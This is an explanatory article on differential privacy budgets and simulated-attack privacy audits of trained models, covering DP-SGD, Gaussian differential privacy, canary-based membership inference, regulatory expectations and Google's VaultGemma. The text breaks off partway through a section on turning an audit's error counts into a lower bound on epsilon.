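# Privacy auditing by simulated attack and the differential privacy budget: how the two measure leakage from trained models, and where they disagree

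## What do a privacy budget and a privacy audit measure?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of algorithms that process data about people. An algorithm with this property gives nearly the same results whether or not any one person's record is in the data. In machine learning, the algorithm is a training procedure and the result is a trained model. The privacy budget, written epsilon or ε, limits how much the results can differ, so a smaller ε means the model can reveal less about any single record. Developers derive the budget by proof from the design of the training procedure. In a privacy audit, an auditor experimentally attacks the training procedure, counts how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow that success rate.

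A privacy budget and a privacy audit rarely give the same figure. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model and publishes it with a proof that ε is at most 8. An auditor attacks the training procedure and can show only that ε is at least 3. Both results can be correct, in which case the real ε is between 3 and 8. The proof covers every possible attack, and it may allow for more leakage than ever occurs. The auditor's figure depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack might have shown a higher ε. If the auditor had shown that ε was at least 9, there would have to be an error in the proof, the code or the audit.

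Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers with a proven ε of 10. One type of attack gave a measured ε of 2.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 3.46 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These figures are estimates, because the team used two statistical shortcuts, common in the field, that can push the figures above a formal lower bound.

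### The definition and the true epsilon

Two datasets are neighbours if one is the other plus a single record, a definition known as the add/remove convention. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) instead compares datasets of equal size that differ in one record. A value of ε under one convention does not carry over unchanged to the other.

Let M be a randomised training procedure, so that two runs on the same data give different models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

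$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

S can be any set of models, such as all those that label Alice's scan correctly. If training without her scan produces such a model 10% of the time, then at ε = 1 training with her scan can do so at most about 27% of the time, because e¹ is about 2.72. The inequality must hold in both directions, so adding the scan cannot make any outcome much rarer either.

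The term δ is a small allowance for violations of the bound set by ε. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, advise a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. This is because a program that published one record at random from a dataset of N would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. An ε therefore means little without its δ. Experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, usually set δ to 0.00001.

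For a fixed δ, every procedure has a smallest ε for which the inequality holds. Modi and colleagues treat this as the procedure's true privacy parameter and write it as

$$\varepsilon^{*}(\delta) = \ln \sup_{D,D'}\ \sup_{S}\ \frac{\Pr[M(D) \in S] - \delta}{\Pr[M(D') \in S]} ,$$

where "sup" means the largest value over all neighbouring pairs and all sets of outputs. Nobody can compute this directly for a neural network, because there are far too many datasets and outputs to try. The formula does show why the two methods approach ε* from opposite sides. To prove an upper bound, one needs an argument that holds for all pairs and all sets at once. For a lower bound, a single pair and a single set are enough, if one can estimate the two probabilities by running the procedure many times. Chance can distort those estimates, so an audit's ε is a lower bound only at a stated level of confidence,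 such as 95%.

Audits of the same procedure can give different results without contradicting one another, because each result is only a lower bound on the true ε. For the same CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of 10, Modi and colleagues obtained 0.47 when they planted a photograph with a wrong label, 1.14 with an image altered to mislead the classifier, and 2.93 with an artificial image built along the direction in which the training data varies least. Only the highest bound matters, and a low one may just mean that the auditor planted an image that exposed little of the leakage.

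### The attacker's error rates

The definition has a second reading, in terms of an attacker who has to guess. The attacker receives a model, knows everything about the training data except whether Alice's record was in it, and must answer yes or no. The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of a yes when the record was absent. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance of a yes when it was present. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, write the definition directly as a limit on these rates, for every possible attack:

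$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta .$$

The definition also requires a second inequality with the two rates swapped. This is the earlier formula, with S as the set of models for which the attacker answers yes.

If ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% can have a true positive rate of at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%. In a test of 10,000 people whose records were in the training data and 10,000 whose records were not, the attack will on average correctly name at most about 272 of the first group and wrongly name about 100 of the second, so a positive result is weak evidence that a person's record was in the data.

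An auditor uses the same inequality in reverse, to infer a lower bound on ε from an attack's success. An attack that reliably reaches 20% true positives at 1% false positives is impossible at ε = 1, so the procedure's true ε must be larger. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the inequality allows any true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. This is one reason large budgets are hard to interpret.

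### The trade-off curve and Gaussian differential privacy

A single pair (ε, δ) is a coarse description of what an attacker can do. The full description is a curve. For each false positive rate α, it gives the lowest false negative rate β (the share of present records that the attacker misses) that any attack can reach. With P for the distribution of models when the record is absent and Q for the distribution when it is present, Dong and colleagues define this trade-off curve as

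$$T(P,Q)(\alpha) = \inf\{\beta_{\phi} : \alpha_{\phi} \le \alpha\},$$

where φ runs over all possible guessing rules. An attacker who ignores the model and says yes at random 10% of the time has a false positive rate of 10% and misses 90% of the records that were present. Blind guessing thus traces the straight line β = 1 − α, and a procedure whose curve is that line leaks nothing. The further the curve sags below the line, the better an attacker can do.

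A pair (ε, δ) also corresponds to a trade-off curve, made up of straight segments. The curve of a real training procedure lies on or above it and may touch it at only a few points. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, recomputed the guarantee of a published CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified ε of 8 at δ = 0.00001. At a false positive rate of 10%, the pair alone would allow an attacker to identify 99.95% of the records that were in the training data, while the full curve allows at most 61%.

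Reporting a whole curve is awkward, and Dong and colleagues proposed a family of curves with a single parameter, μ. Picture two bell curves of standard width, one centred at 0 and the other at μ. Someone draws one number from one of them, and the attacker has to say which. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if detecting any single record is at least as hard as this. The trade-off curve of the bell-curve game is

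$$G_{\mu}(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\big),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For μ = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker says "shifted" only for numbers above 2.33, because the unshifted bell exceeds that value 1% of the time. The shifted bell exceeds it 9.2% of the time, so 9.2% is the highest possible true positive rate.

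Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline, and μ = 3 as basically no privacy, because an attacker can then keep both error rates to about 7%. In Gomez and colleagues' conversion table, at δ = 0.00001, an ε of 1 corresponds to μ = 0.27, an ε of 4 to μ = 0.92, and an ε of 10 to μ = 2. In the worked case above, μ = 0.27 limits the true positive rate at 1% false positives to about 2.0%, compared with the 2.7% that the (ε, δ) pair alone allowed.

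The CIFAR-10 classifier satisfies 1.57-GDP, and its exact curve is almost indistinguishable from the Gaussian one. Gomez and colleagues found that the Gaussian curve fits equally well for most private training with a realistic amount of noise and several hundred steps or more. Not every mechanism fits this well. For example, a mechanism that works perfectly most of the time but very occasionally publishes a record can satisfy (ε, δ)-DP with a small δ, but it does not satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ. The Gaussian form has still become popular for auditing trained models, partly because it gives tighter results, according to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026).

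### One step of private training, and ten thousand

Ordinary neural network training repeats a small step many times. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient for each one (the direction to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example), and moves the parameters along the average of these gradients. This procedure does not limit how much an unusual example can influence the model. Abadi and colleagues described the variant that has become standard for private training, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

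1. Sample. The program includes each of the N training examples in the batch independently, with probability q. This is Poisson sampling, and the batch size varies from step to step around an average of L = qN.
2. Clip. It computes each example's gradient and, if the gradient is longer than a fixed length C, shrinks it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
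3. Sum. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. Add noise. To every coordinate of the sum it adds a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Update. It divides by L and moves the parameters θ against the result, scaled by a learning rate η.

In one line, with B for the batch and g_i for the gradient of example i,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\Big(\sum_{i \in B} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big).$$

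Clipping ensures that one example can move the sum by at most C. The noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction, so the example shifts the sum by at most 1/σ standard deviations. If the batch is certain to contain the example whenever the dataset does, this is exactly the game with two bell curves, and the step satisfies μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ.

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one leaks a little information about the training data. An accountant is the calculation that turns the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps into one ε for the whole run. Adding up the ε of each step gives a valid bound, but it is too loose to be useful. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that for accurate networks this sum is far more than 10,000, while better accounting gives an ε of less than 10 for the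 same algorithm.

Abadi and colleagues improved on this with their moments accountant, which tracks the privacy loss. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an output with the record in the training data and its probability without it. The noise makes the privacy loss random. The moments accountant bounds its moments (averages that capture how often large losses occur) at each step, adds these bounds over all steps, and converts the total into an ε at the chosen δ. For σ = 4, a sampling rate of 1% and 10,000 steps, this gives ε = 1.26 at δ = 0.00001, while the best general theorem available before gives 9.34. The training run and its leakage are the same in both cases, and the lower ε comes from a better proof.

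The same case shows how much of the protection comes from random sampling. Under μ-GDP, steps combine by the square root of the sum of squares. If every batch contained every training example, 10,000 steps at μ = 1/4 each would combine to μ = 25, which gives practically no privacy. With 1% sampling, a given training example takes part in about 100 steps. An attacker who knew which 100 would face μ = 2.5, or an ε above 10. The figure of 1.26 is possible because the attacker does not know which steps used the example. It therefore depends on the program drawing its batches as the proof assumes, and some software shuffles the data into fixed batches instead.

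Accountants have since become very precise. Gomez and colleagues consider the current numerical ones exact for practical purposes, because audits with the strongest permitted attacker give almost the same values.

### Membership inference, canaries and the auditor's setting

Most audits centre on membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. Shokri and colleagues formalised it in 2017. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes that auditors can also use it to measure leakage from models with no formal privacy guarantee.

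Because the definition of differential privacy covers every neighbouring pair of datasets, the auditor may choose the extra record, called a canary. A well-chosen canary makes leakage easier to detect. Modi and colleagues followed the usual routine in their audits. For each audit they trained 400 models, 200 with the canary in the data and 200 without. They then computed each model's loss on the canary, which is low when the model predicts the canary's label confidently. A model that has memorised the canary tends to have a low loss on it, so the auditor sets a threshold, answers "present" for every model with a loss below it, and counts the errors. The auditor then calculates an ε from the error counts, with a margin for chance.

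The setting of an audit depends partly on what the attacker sees. In the full-state setting, the attacker sees the model after every update, as the standard proof for DP-SGD assumes. In the hidden-state setting, the attacker sees only the final model. A more limited attacker can only send the final model questions and read its answers. The literature often uses "white-box" and "black-box" for these levels of access, but inconsistently, as Modi and colleagues point out. A "black-box" audit may or may not let the attacker inspect the final model's parameters.

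The other choice is what the attacker inserts. An input canary is an ordinary training example, such as an image with a label, and the training program computes its gradient as usual. With a gradient canary, the auditor gives the program a gradient directly, often one with the value C in a single coordinate and zeros everywhere else, which stands out from the other gradients. DP-SGD's proof allows for this because it assumes nothing about a gradient except its clipped length. A real attacker may not be able to do it. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and exchange updates, a participant may well see the intermediate models but may not be able to insert arbitrary gradients. If a hospital trains on its own machines and publishes only the finished model, an attacker can do neither. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai,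 Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists a still stronger option from early audits, in which the attacker chooses the entire dataset. This tests the proof severely but usually produces a useless model.

The true ε* depends on what counts as the procedure's output. An attacker who holds every intermediate model can ignore all but the last, so a lower bound measured on the final model also holds for this stronger attacker. Likewise, an upper bound proved for an attacker who sees everything also holds for one who sees less. The hospital's 3 and 8 are therefore valid limits in both settings, even if the auditor looked only at the final model and the proof assumed that everything was visible. But the true values in the two settings may be far apart. If ε* is 7.9 for the full sequence of updates and 3.1 for the final model, the proof and the audit differ by 5 even though each is almost exact for its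 own setting.

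## Why attack a model that already has a privacy budget?

A proven budget already sets a limit that holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. An audit can only add a lower bound, and sometimes requires hundreds of extra training runs. Practitioners run audits anyway, mostly because a large ε rules out very little, models with the same ε can leak very different amounts, and many models have no ε at all. Regulators have also begun to ask for attack tests. Some theorists answer that people are misreading ε, and that a budget, properly converted, already limits the attacks that matter.

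### Useful models tend to have large budgets

The accuracy lost with a small budget is easiest to see in image classification. Gomez and colleagues reproduce the results of a 2022 study by De and colleagues, who trained classifiers at several budgets. The figures are percentages of test images that the classifier labels correctly. ImageNet is a set of about 1.3 million photographs, and JFT-4B is a much larger internal Google collection.

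| Budget | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, after pre-training on ImageNet | CIFAR-100, after pre-training on ImageNet | ImageNet, from scratch | ImageNet, after pre-training on JFT-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 56.8 | 94.7 | 70.3 | – | 84.4 |
| ε = 2 | 65.9 | 95.4 | 74.7 | – | 85.6 |
| ε = 4 | 73.5 | 96.1 | 79.2 | – | 86.0 |
| ε = 8 | 81.4 | 96.7 | 81.8 | 32.4 | 86.7 |

The best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without privacy exceed 99% accuracy, according to Modi and colleagues. A developer who trains privately from scratch loses about 18 points at ε = 8 and another 25 at ε = 1. Pre-training on other images recovers most of the loss, but the budget then covers only the images in the private stage, so a person whose photograph is in the pre-training data gets no guarantee.

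Many developers accept an ε of 8 or 10, and at that level the definition of differential privacy alone does not rule out an almost perfect attack.

Better engineering may not remove the problem. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that DP-SGD needs a minimum amount of noise before its worst-case guarantee can be strong. They consider a single pass over the data, in which the program shuffles the records and splits them into M batches, so that Alice's record enters exactly one batch. The worst-case attacker knows all the other records and can subtract their gradients. This leaves M numbers, one per batch. All of them are pure noise except the one from Alice's batch, which is shifted by 1/σ standard deviations. The attacker does not know which batch that was, and simply checks whether the largest of the M numbers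 exceeds a threshold. The largest of M pure-noise numbers is on average no more than √(2 ln M), so a bigger shift than that tends to stand out. Either the noise multiplier satisfies

$$\sigma \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \ln M}}$$

or the attacker does far better than guessing.

For CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, M is 390 and the minimum is 0.29. At any noise level below that, this simple test detects Alice's record more than half the time, with a false positive rate of at most 12%. The minimum falls slowly as the dataset grows, and is still 0.17 for 5.8 billion image-text pairs. The result also holds for Poisson sampling, though the attacker's advantage is somewhat smaller.

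Ertan and van Dijk then trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with σ at this minimum. After 10 passes over the data, accuracy was 40.4%, compared with 80.1% without noise or clipping. The protection was still poor, because ε, as computed by a privacy accountant, was at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 103.7 after ten.

The halved accuracy reflects small batches more than private training in general. In the same experiments, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 61.9% with batches of 512 and 25 passes. De and colleagues reached their 81.4% at ε = 8 despite a much larger noise multiplier, 9.4, because their batches averaged 16,384 images. Their noise, spread over the batch, was only about a quarter as strong as Ertan and van Dijk's. A developer with enough computing power can therefore recover some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Ertan and van Dijk blame the assumption of an attacker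 who sees everything, rather than concluding that private learning is infeasible, and suggest weaker but still meaningful privacy notions as one way forward.

Modi and colleagues propose that developers try to lower the audited ε as a separate goal, alongside lowering the proven one.

### Models with the same budget can leak different amounts

If ε captured everything about a model's leakage, two models with the same ε and similar quality should leak about equally. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, tested this on language models. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on 33,000 samples from the emails of the energy company Enron, and two sizes of Llama-2 on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles. At each budget, from ε = 1 to 16, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep ε the same. They tried 60 combinations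 per setting for Llama-2 and 15 or 23 for GPT-2, depending on its size. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the starting point, so a model could not look private simply because it had learned nothing.

Leakage from Llama-2 was measured by asking each model which genre an invented author writes in and counting how often the answer contained the right one. For GPT-2, the measure was the length of the shortest prompt that made the model produce a secret such as a phone number. If a short prompt produces a long secret, the model has memorized the secret firmly.

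At ε = 8, some 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models revealed the genre of more than 80% of the authors, while others revealed almost nothing. This spread grew with the privacy budget, model size and dataset size, and it was far larger than the differences between repeated runs with the same settings.

Raising any of the three training settings increased leakage. In a regression on the logarithms of the settings for the smaller GPT-2, the coefficient was 0.51 for the learning rate, 0.37 for the number of steps and 0.13 for the batch size. Developers often raise these same settings to regain accuracy at a fixed ε, so some of that accuracy comes with extra leakage that ε does not reflect. Hu and colleagues found that, for the same total computation, larger batches and fewer steps leaked less.

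The effect of the learning rate is the most informative, because a privacy accountant does not use the learning rate. It drops out of the standard proof because an attacker who sees every intermediate model can divide it out of each update. If the attacker sees only the final model, the learning rate may matter a great deal.

Suppose a regulator wants to use ε as a standard. It tests one model with ε = 4, finds the leakage acceptable and then approves every model with ε of 4 or less. Another model with the same or even a lower ε may leak much more than the one tested. Hu and colleagues warn policymakers against using the budget as a certificate in this way.

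Hu and colleagues' results do not show that any guarantee failed. In the ε = 8 example, they had expanded the dataset fourfold by paraphrasing, so facts about one author recur in several records, whereas ε protects one record at a time. They describe a gap between what differential privacy promises and the memorisation they measured. They also ran an ordinary audit, comparing the models' losses on planted canaries. The audited ε differed between models but had almost no relation to memorisation (a rank correlation of −0.13), so they had to test directly whether a model repeats secrets.

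### Models without any budget

Models trained without differential privacy have no proven upper bound on leakage, so an attack is the only way to put a number on it. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* that the use of differential privacy in large-scale training remains limited, because it reduces accuracy too much and would force companies to rebuild their data-processing systems. An attack gives only a lower bound. If an audit shows that ε is at least 3, the true value could be 4 or 400, and no privacy accountant can narrow the range because the training added no calibrated noise.

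Even this floor is hard for an outsider to obtain. Most audits require the auditor to retrain the model or plant canaries in its data, and usually only the company that built the model can do that. Cebere and colleagues call the result an "accountability gap", in which the systems with the greatest privacy risks are the hardest for independent auditors to examine. Their method needs only the finished model and examples known to be inside or outside its training data.

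### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

In Europe, attack tests can help decide whether data protection law applies to a model. The General Data Protection Regulation covers only personal data, so a model that counts as anonymous falls outside it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out a test for anonymity in December 2024. According to its slides (EDPB, 2025), a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain such data by sending it queries.

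The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists what regulators should examine when a company claims that its model is anonymous, including the choice of training data, internal or external audits, and documentation. The company should also test the model against attribute inference, membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024), a summary of the opinion by the law firm Fox Rothschild, includes differential privacy among the training methods that support a claim of anonymity. It adds that the documentation should cover the model's theoretical resistance to re-identification. A company can offer its privacy budget as evidence, but the board also lists attack tests.

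*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is meant to help organisations judge the privacy promises made to them. NIST's announcement gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines describe a "differential privacy pyramid" of several factors to consider, so a buyer who follows them has to look beyond the value of ε. They also list "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working systems.

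Other rules do not mention ε. Guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization and the European Medicines Agency refer instead to the risk of re-identification or inference, as Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro of Lausanne University Hospital point out in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview for SYNTHIA, a European research project on health data. A hospital that has to keep this risk below a set level needs to know how much risk its ε allows.

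### Converting a budget into a limit on attacks

Theorists would tell the hospital that a proven privacy budget limits how well any particular attack can do, and that the usual way of calculating that limit is far too pessimistic.

Take ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, and an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1%. The second inequality in the definition says that the attacker must miss at least this share of the records that were present:

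$$\beta \ge e^{-8}\,(1 - 0.00001 - 0.01) \approx 0.00033 .$$

The true positive rate can therefore be as high as 99.97%, and some procedures with this guarantee reach that limit. For example, a program that reports whether Alice is in the data, correctly 99.97% of the time and incorrectly otherwise, satisfies ε = 8 but gives Alice practically no protection.

DP-SGD behaves differently from that program because it is built from the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise to a result. A Gaussian mechanism that satisfies the same pair (8, 0.00001) has μ = 1.67. With the same threshold of 2.33 as in the earlier μ = 1 example, the true positive rate is Φ(1.67 − 2.33), or about 25%. The two mechanisms have the same ε and δ, but the highest possible true positive rate is 99.97% for the program and about 25% for the Gaussian mechanism.

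A limit of 25% is still weak protection. In a test with 10,000 people from each group, the attacker could correctly name about 2,500 of those in the data and wrongly name about 100 of the others, so about 96% of the people named would be in the data. If only 100 of 10,000 people were in the data, the same attack would correctly name about 25 and wrongly name about 99.

Gomez and colleagues want developers to report μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, instead of ε. They argue that a reporting standard should consist of one or two numbers, rank procedures correctly and describe common procedures accurately. An (ε, δ) pair doesn't reliably rank procedures, because values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, and one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31. The first is more private because its μ is smaller, even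 though its ε is larger.

To obtain μ, a developer uses a privacy accountant to compute the exact trade-off curve, then finds the smallest μ whose curve nowhere rises above it. The guarantee is valid even where the fit is poor. Accuracy is measured by how far the reported curve has to shift to match the exact one. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8, the shift is 21.7% for the (ε, δ) pair and 0.1% for μ. If the shift is below 1%, the reported μ overstates an attacker's best possible advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, by no more than 2 percentage points.

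Membership is often not what people worry about most. Alice may not mind if someone learns that her record was in a dataset, but she may mind if they learn her diagnosis. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derive one bound for several such attacks. Their attacker knows every record except Alice's and has some idea of what hers might contain. The attacker may try to find a description that fits only her record, to infer one of its attributes or to rebuild the whole record. With f for the trade-off curve, the bound is

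$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline}),$$

where the baseline is the attacker's best chance of success without the model.

For each possible version of Alice's record, some set of models would lead the attacker to guess that version correctly. If training had not used her record, the model would contain no information about it, so the probability of producing a model in the matching set, averaged over the versions, would be at most the baseline. Differential privacy limits how much using the record can raise this probability for each version: if it is p without the record, it is at most 1 − f(p) with it, where f is the trade-off curve. Because f is convex, the same bound holds for the averages over all versions.

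Gomez and colleagues list values for the Gaussian curve. Each value is the highest success rate that any attacker can reach.

| Chance of success without the model | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 1.5 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.33% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 20.4% | 37.2% |
| 10% | 21.7% | 38.9% | 58.6% | 76.4% |
| 50% | 69.2% | 84.1% | 93.3% | 97.7% |

If Alice's record contains a random four-digit PIN, the attacker starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it and can reach at most 1.3% at μ = 1.5. For a yes-or-no fact with equally likely answers, the limit at the same μ is 93.3%. Hard-to-guess details therefore keep much more of their protection at a large budget than easy ones.

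Kulynych and colleagues calculated how much the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute, at the baseline that is worst for privacy. For the same release and the same noise, a standard conversion from ε gives more than 99 percentage points, an older method based on Rényi differential privacy (a variant that tracks averages of the privacy loss) gives 73, and their own bound gives 52.

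A tighter bound also lets a developer add less noise for the same level of risk. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts, and limited the increase in an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record to 15 percentage points. With the noise that the older analysis required, the classifier was 52% accurate, barely better than chance. Their bound allowed about 20% less noise, and accuracy rose to 70%.

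*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) proves that a privacy budget also caps counterfactual memorisation, the difference between a model's expected score on a record when training includes it and when training does not. For scores between 0 and 1, the cap is 0.999 at ε = 8 with δ = 0, and 0.60 under Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1.67.

These conversions depend on an assumed baseline, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose an unrealistically low one to make its risk look small. The limits also apply only to the unit the budget protects. If that unit is a single document, a person who appears in fifty documents can face a much higher risk than the table shows.

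The conversion makes a large ε much easier to interpret, but there are still other reasons to audit. The conversion cannot be applied to a model that has no budget. It also cannot explain the differences that Hu and colleagues found, because the accountant's curve, and therefore μ, does not depend on the learning rate, a limitation they raise. Finally, it holds only if the code does what the proof describes, which an audit can check.

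### How Google reported both for VaultGemma

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, along with its privacy budget and the results of an attack test. In *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the team describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained with a formal privacy guarantee from the start. They did not privately fine-tune an ordinary model because that leaves the pre-training data unprotected and can create a false sense of security.

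The budget is ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This pair alone limits an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% to a true positive rate of 7.4%. The noise multiplier σ was only 0.61, far below the 9.4 of the CIFAR-10 classifier. The low ε is possible because the dataset is so large. Its 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) make about 12.7 billion training sequences. Over 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, a given sequence enters only about four batches, and the attacker does not know which ones. Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb is to expect a good Gaussian fit when σ is at least 2, so a reader cannot simply look up a μ for this model in their conversion table.

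The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training program packs several short documents into one sequence and splits long documents across several. Some documents also occur up to seven times in the training mixture, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. For a document that fills one sequence and occurs seven times, the general rule for groups of records raises the bound on ε from 2 to 14, with a larger δ. The same reasoning applies to a phone number that appears on many web pages. The ε of 2 therefore doesn't apply to a person's data as a whole, although the team filtered out certain personal information before training.

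The budget also made the model less useful. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scores 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 model without differential privacy. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the scores are 39.1% and 61.0%. Sinha and colleagues put the model's overall usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a gap in longer answers too. In texts on AI topics, on average 43.2% of VaultGemma's factual claims were correct, compared with 51.9% of Gemma 3's.

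For the attack test, the team drew about 1 million samples from the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sample and compared its continuation with the next 50. A continuation counted as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if it differed by no more than 10%. All the Gemma models without differential privacy showed some memorisation, and VaultGemma showed none. This tests for regurgitation, one of the attacks on the EDPB's list. It does not produce an empirical ε, and an attacker who only wants to know whether a text was in the training data does not need the model to reproduce it.

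## How does an attack's success rate become an epsilon?

The basic calculation turns an attacker's error counts into an empirical ε using only a logarithm and a margin for chance. It requires a great many training runs, so most recent audits add statistical shortcuts, two of which can raise the result above the true ε.

### The audit game

Annamalai and colleagues describe training with and without a canary as a game. A challenger trains the models, and an adversary scores each one and answers "present" if the score passes a threshold. In practice the auditor plays both parts and so knows which models were trained with the canary.

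Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, applied this game to DP-SGD, where existing attacks did badly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, a standard attack that plants images with a white square in the corner never certified an ε above 0.11, even when training added no noise and so had no finite ε. That attack relies on large gradients, which clipping shrinks. Jagielski and colleagues instead built an image along the direction in which the training data varies least, where even a small change stands out. Modi and colleagues later used the same construction to get their 2.93 on CIFAR-10.

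The procedure has three stages.

1. Train 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, try every threshold on their scores, keep the one that gives the highest ε, and discard the models.
2. Train another 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, apply the chosen threshold, and count the errors.
3. Convert the two error counts into an ε, with a margin for chance.

To strengthen the signal, Jagielski and colleagues planted up to eight copies of the image. If one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε, then eight records can change it by e^(8ε), so they divided the resulting estimate of ε by the number of copies. For a small network trained on shopping records with a proven ε of 4, they measured 0.46. An earlier membership inference attack gave 0.04 on the same network.

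### Scoring a model

The simplest score is the model's loss on the canary, which requires only the finished model and the canary.

A likelihood ratio uses more information. The attacker trains reference models, some with the canary and some without, and fits a bell curve to each group's losses on the canary. For a new model, the score is the height of the "with" curve at that model's loss divided by the height of the "without" curve. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test has a lower false negative rate at the same false positive rate if the attacker knows the two distributions exactly.

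The two scores can disagree. Suppose models trained with the canary have losses around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and models trained without it have losses around 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A loss of 3 is about 3.3 times as likely with the canary as without it. A loss of 1 is about 17 times as likely without the canary, because losses are more spread out without it. An attacker who answers "present" for low losses gets the loss of 1 wrong.

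If the attacker can watch the training, the gradients provide a much stronger score, which the next section covers. A poor score lowers the ε that the auditor can show but never makes the audit invalid, because the guarantee of differential privacy applies to anything computed from the model.

### From error counts to a lower bound

Differential privacy limits the true positive rate to e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate (FNR), so rearranging this limit, and its counterpart with the roles of the two datasets swapped, gives two lower bounds on ε:

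$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}, \qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}} .$$

Both lower bounds on epsilon must hold, so the auditor reports the larger one, or zero if both are negative. The first bound is large when the attacker rarely answers "present" wrongly, and the second is large when the attacker rarely misses a canary.

An attack with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 40% misses 60% of the canaries. The first bound is ln(0.40/0.05) = ln 8, or about 2.1, and the second is ln(0.95/0.60), or about 0.5. The larger bound applies, so ε is at least about 2.1. Including a δ of 0.00001 does not change these rounded figures.

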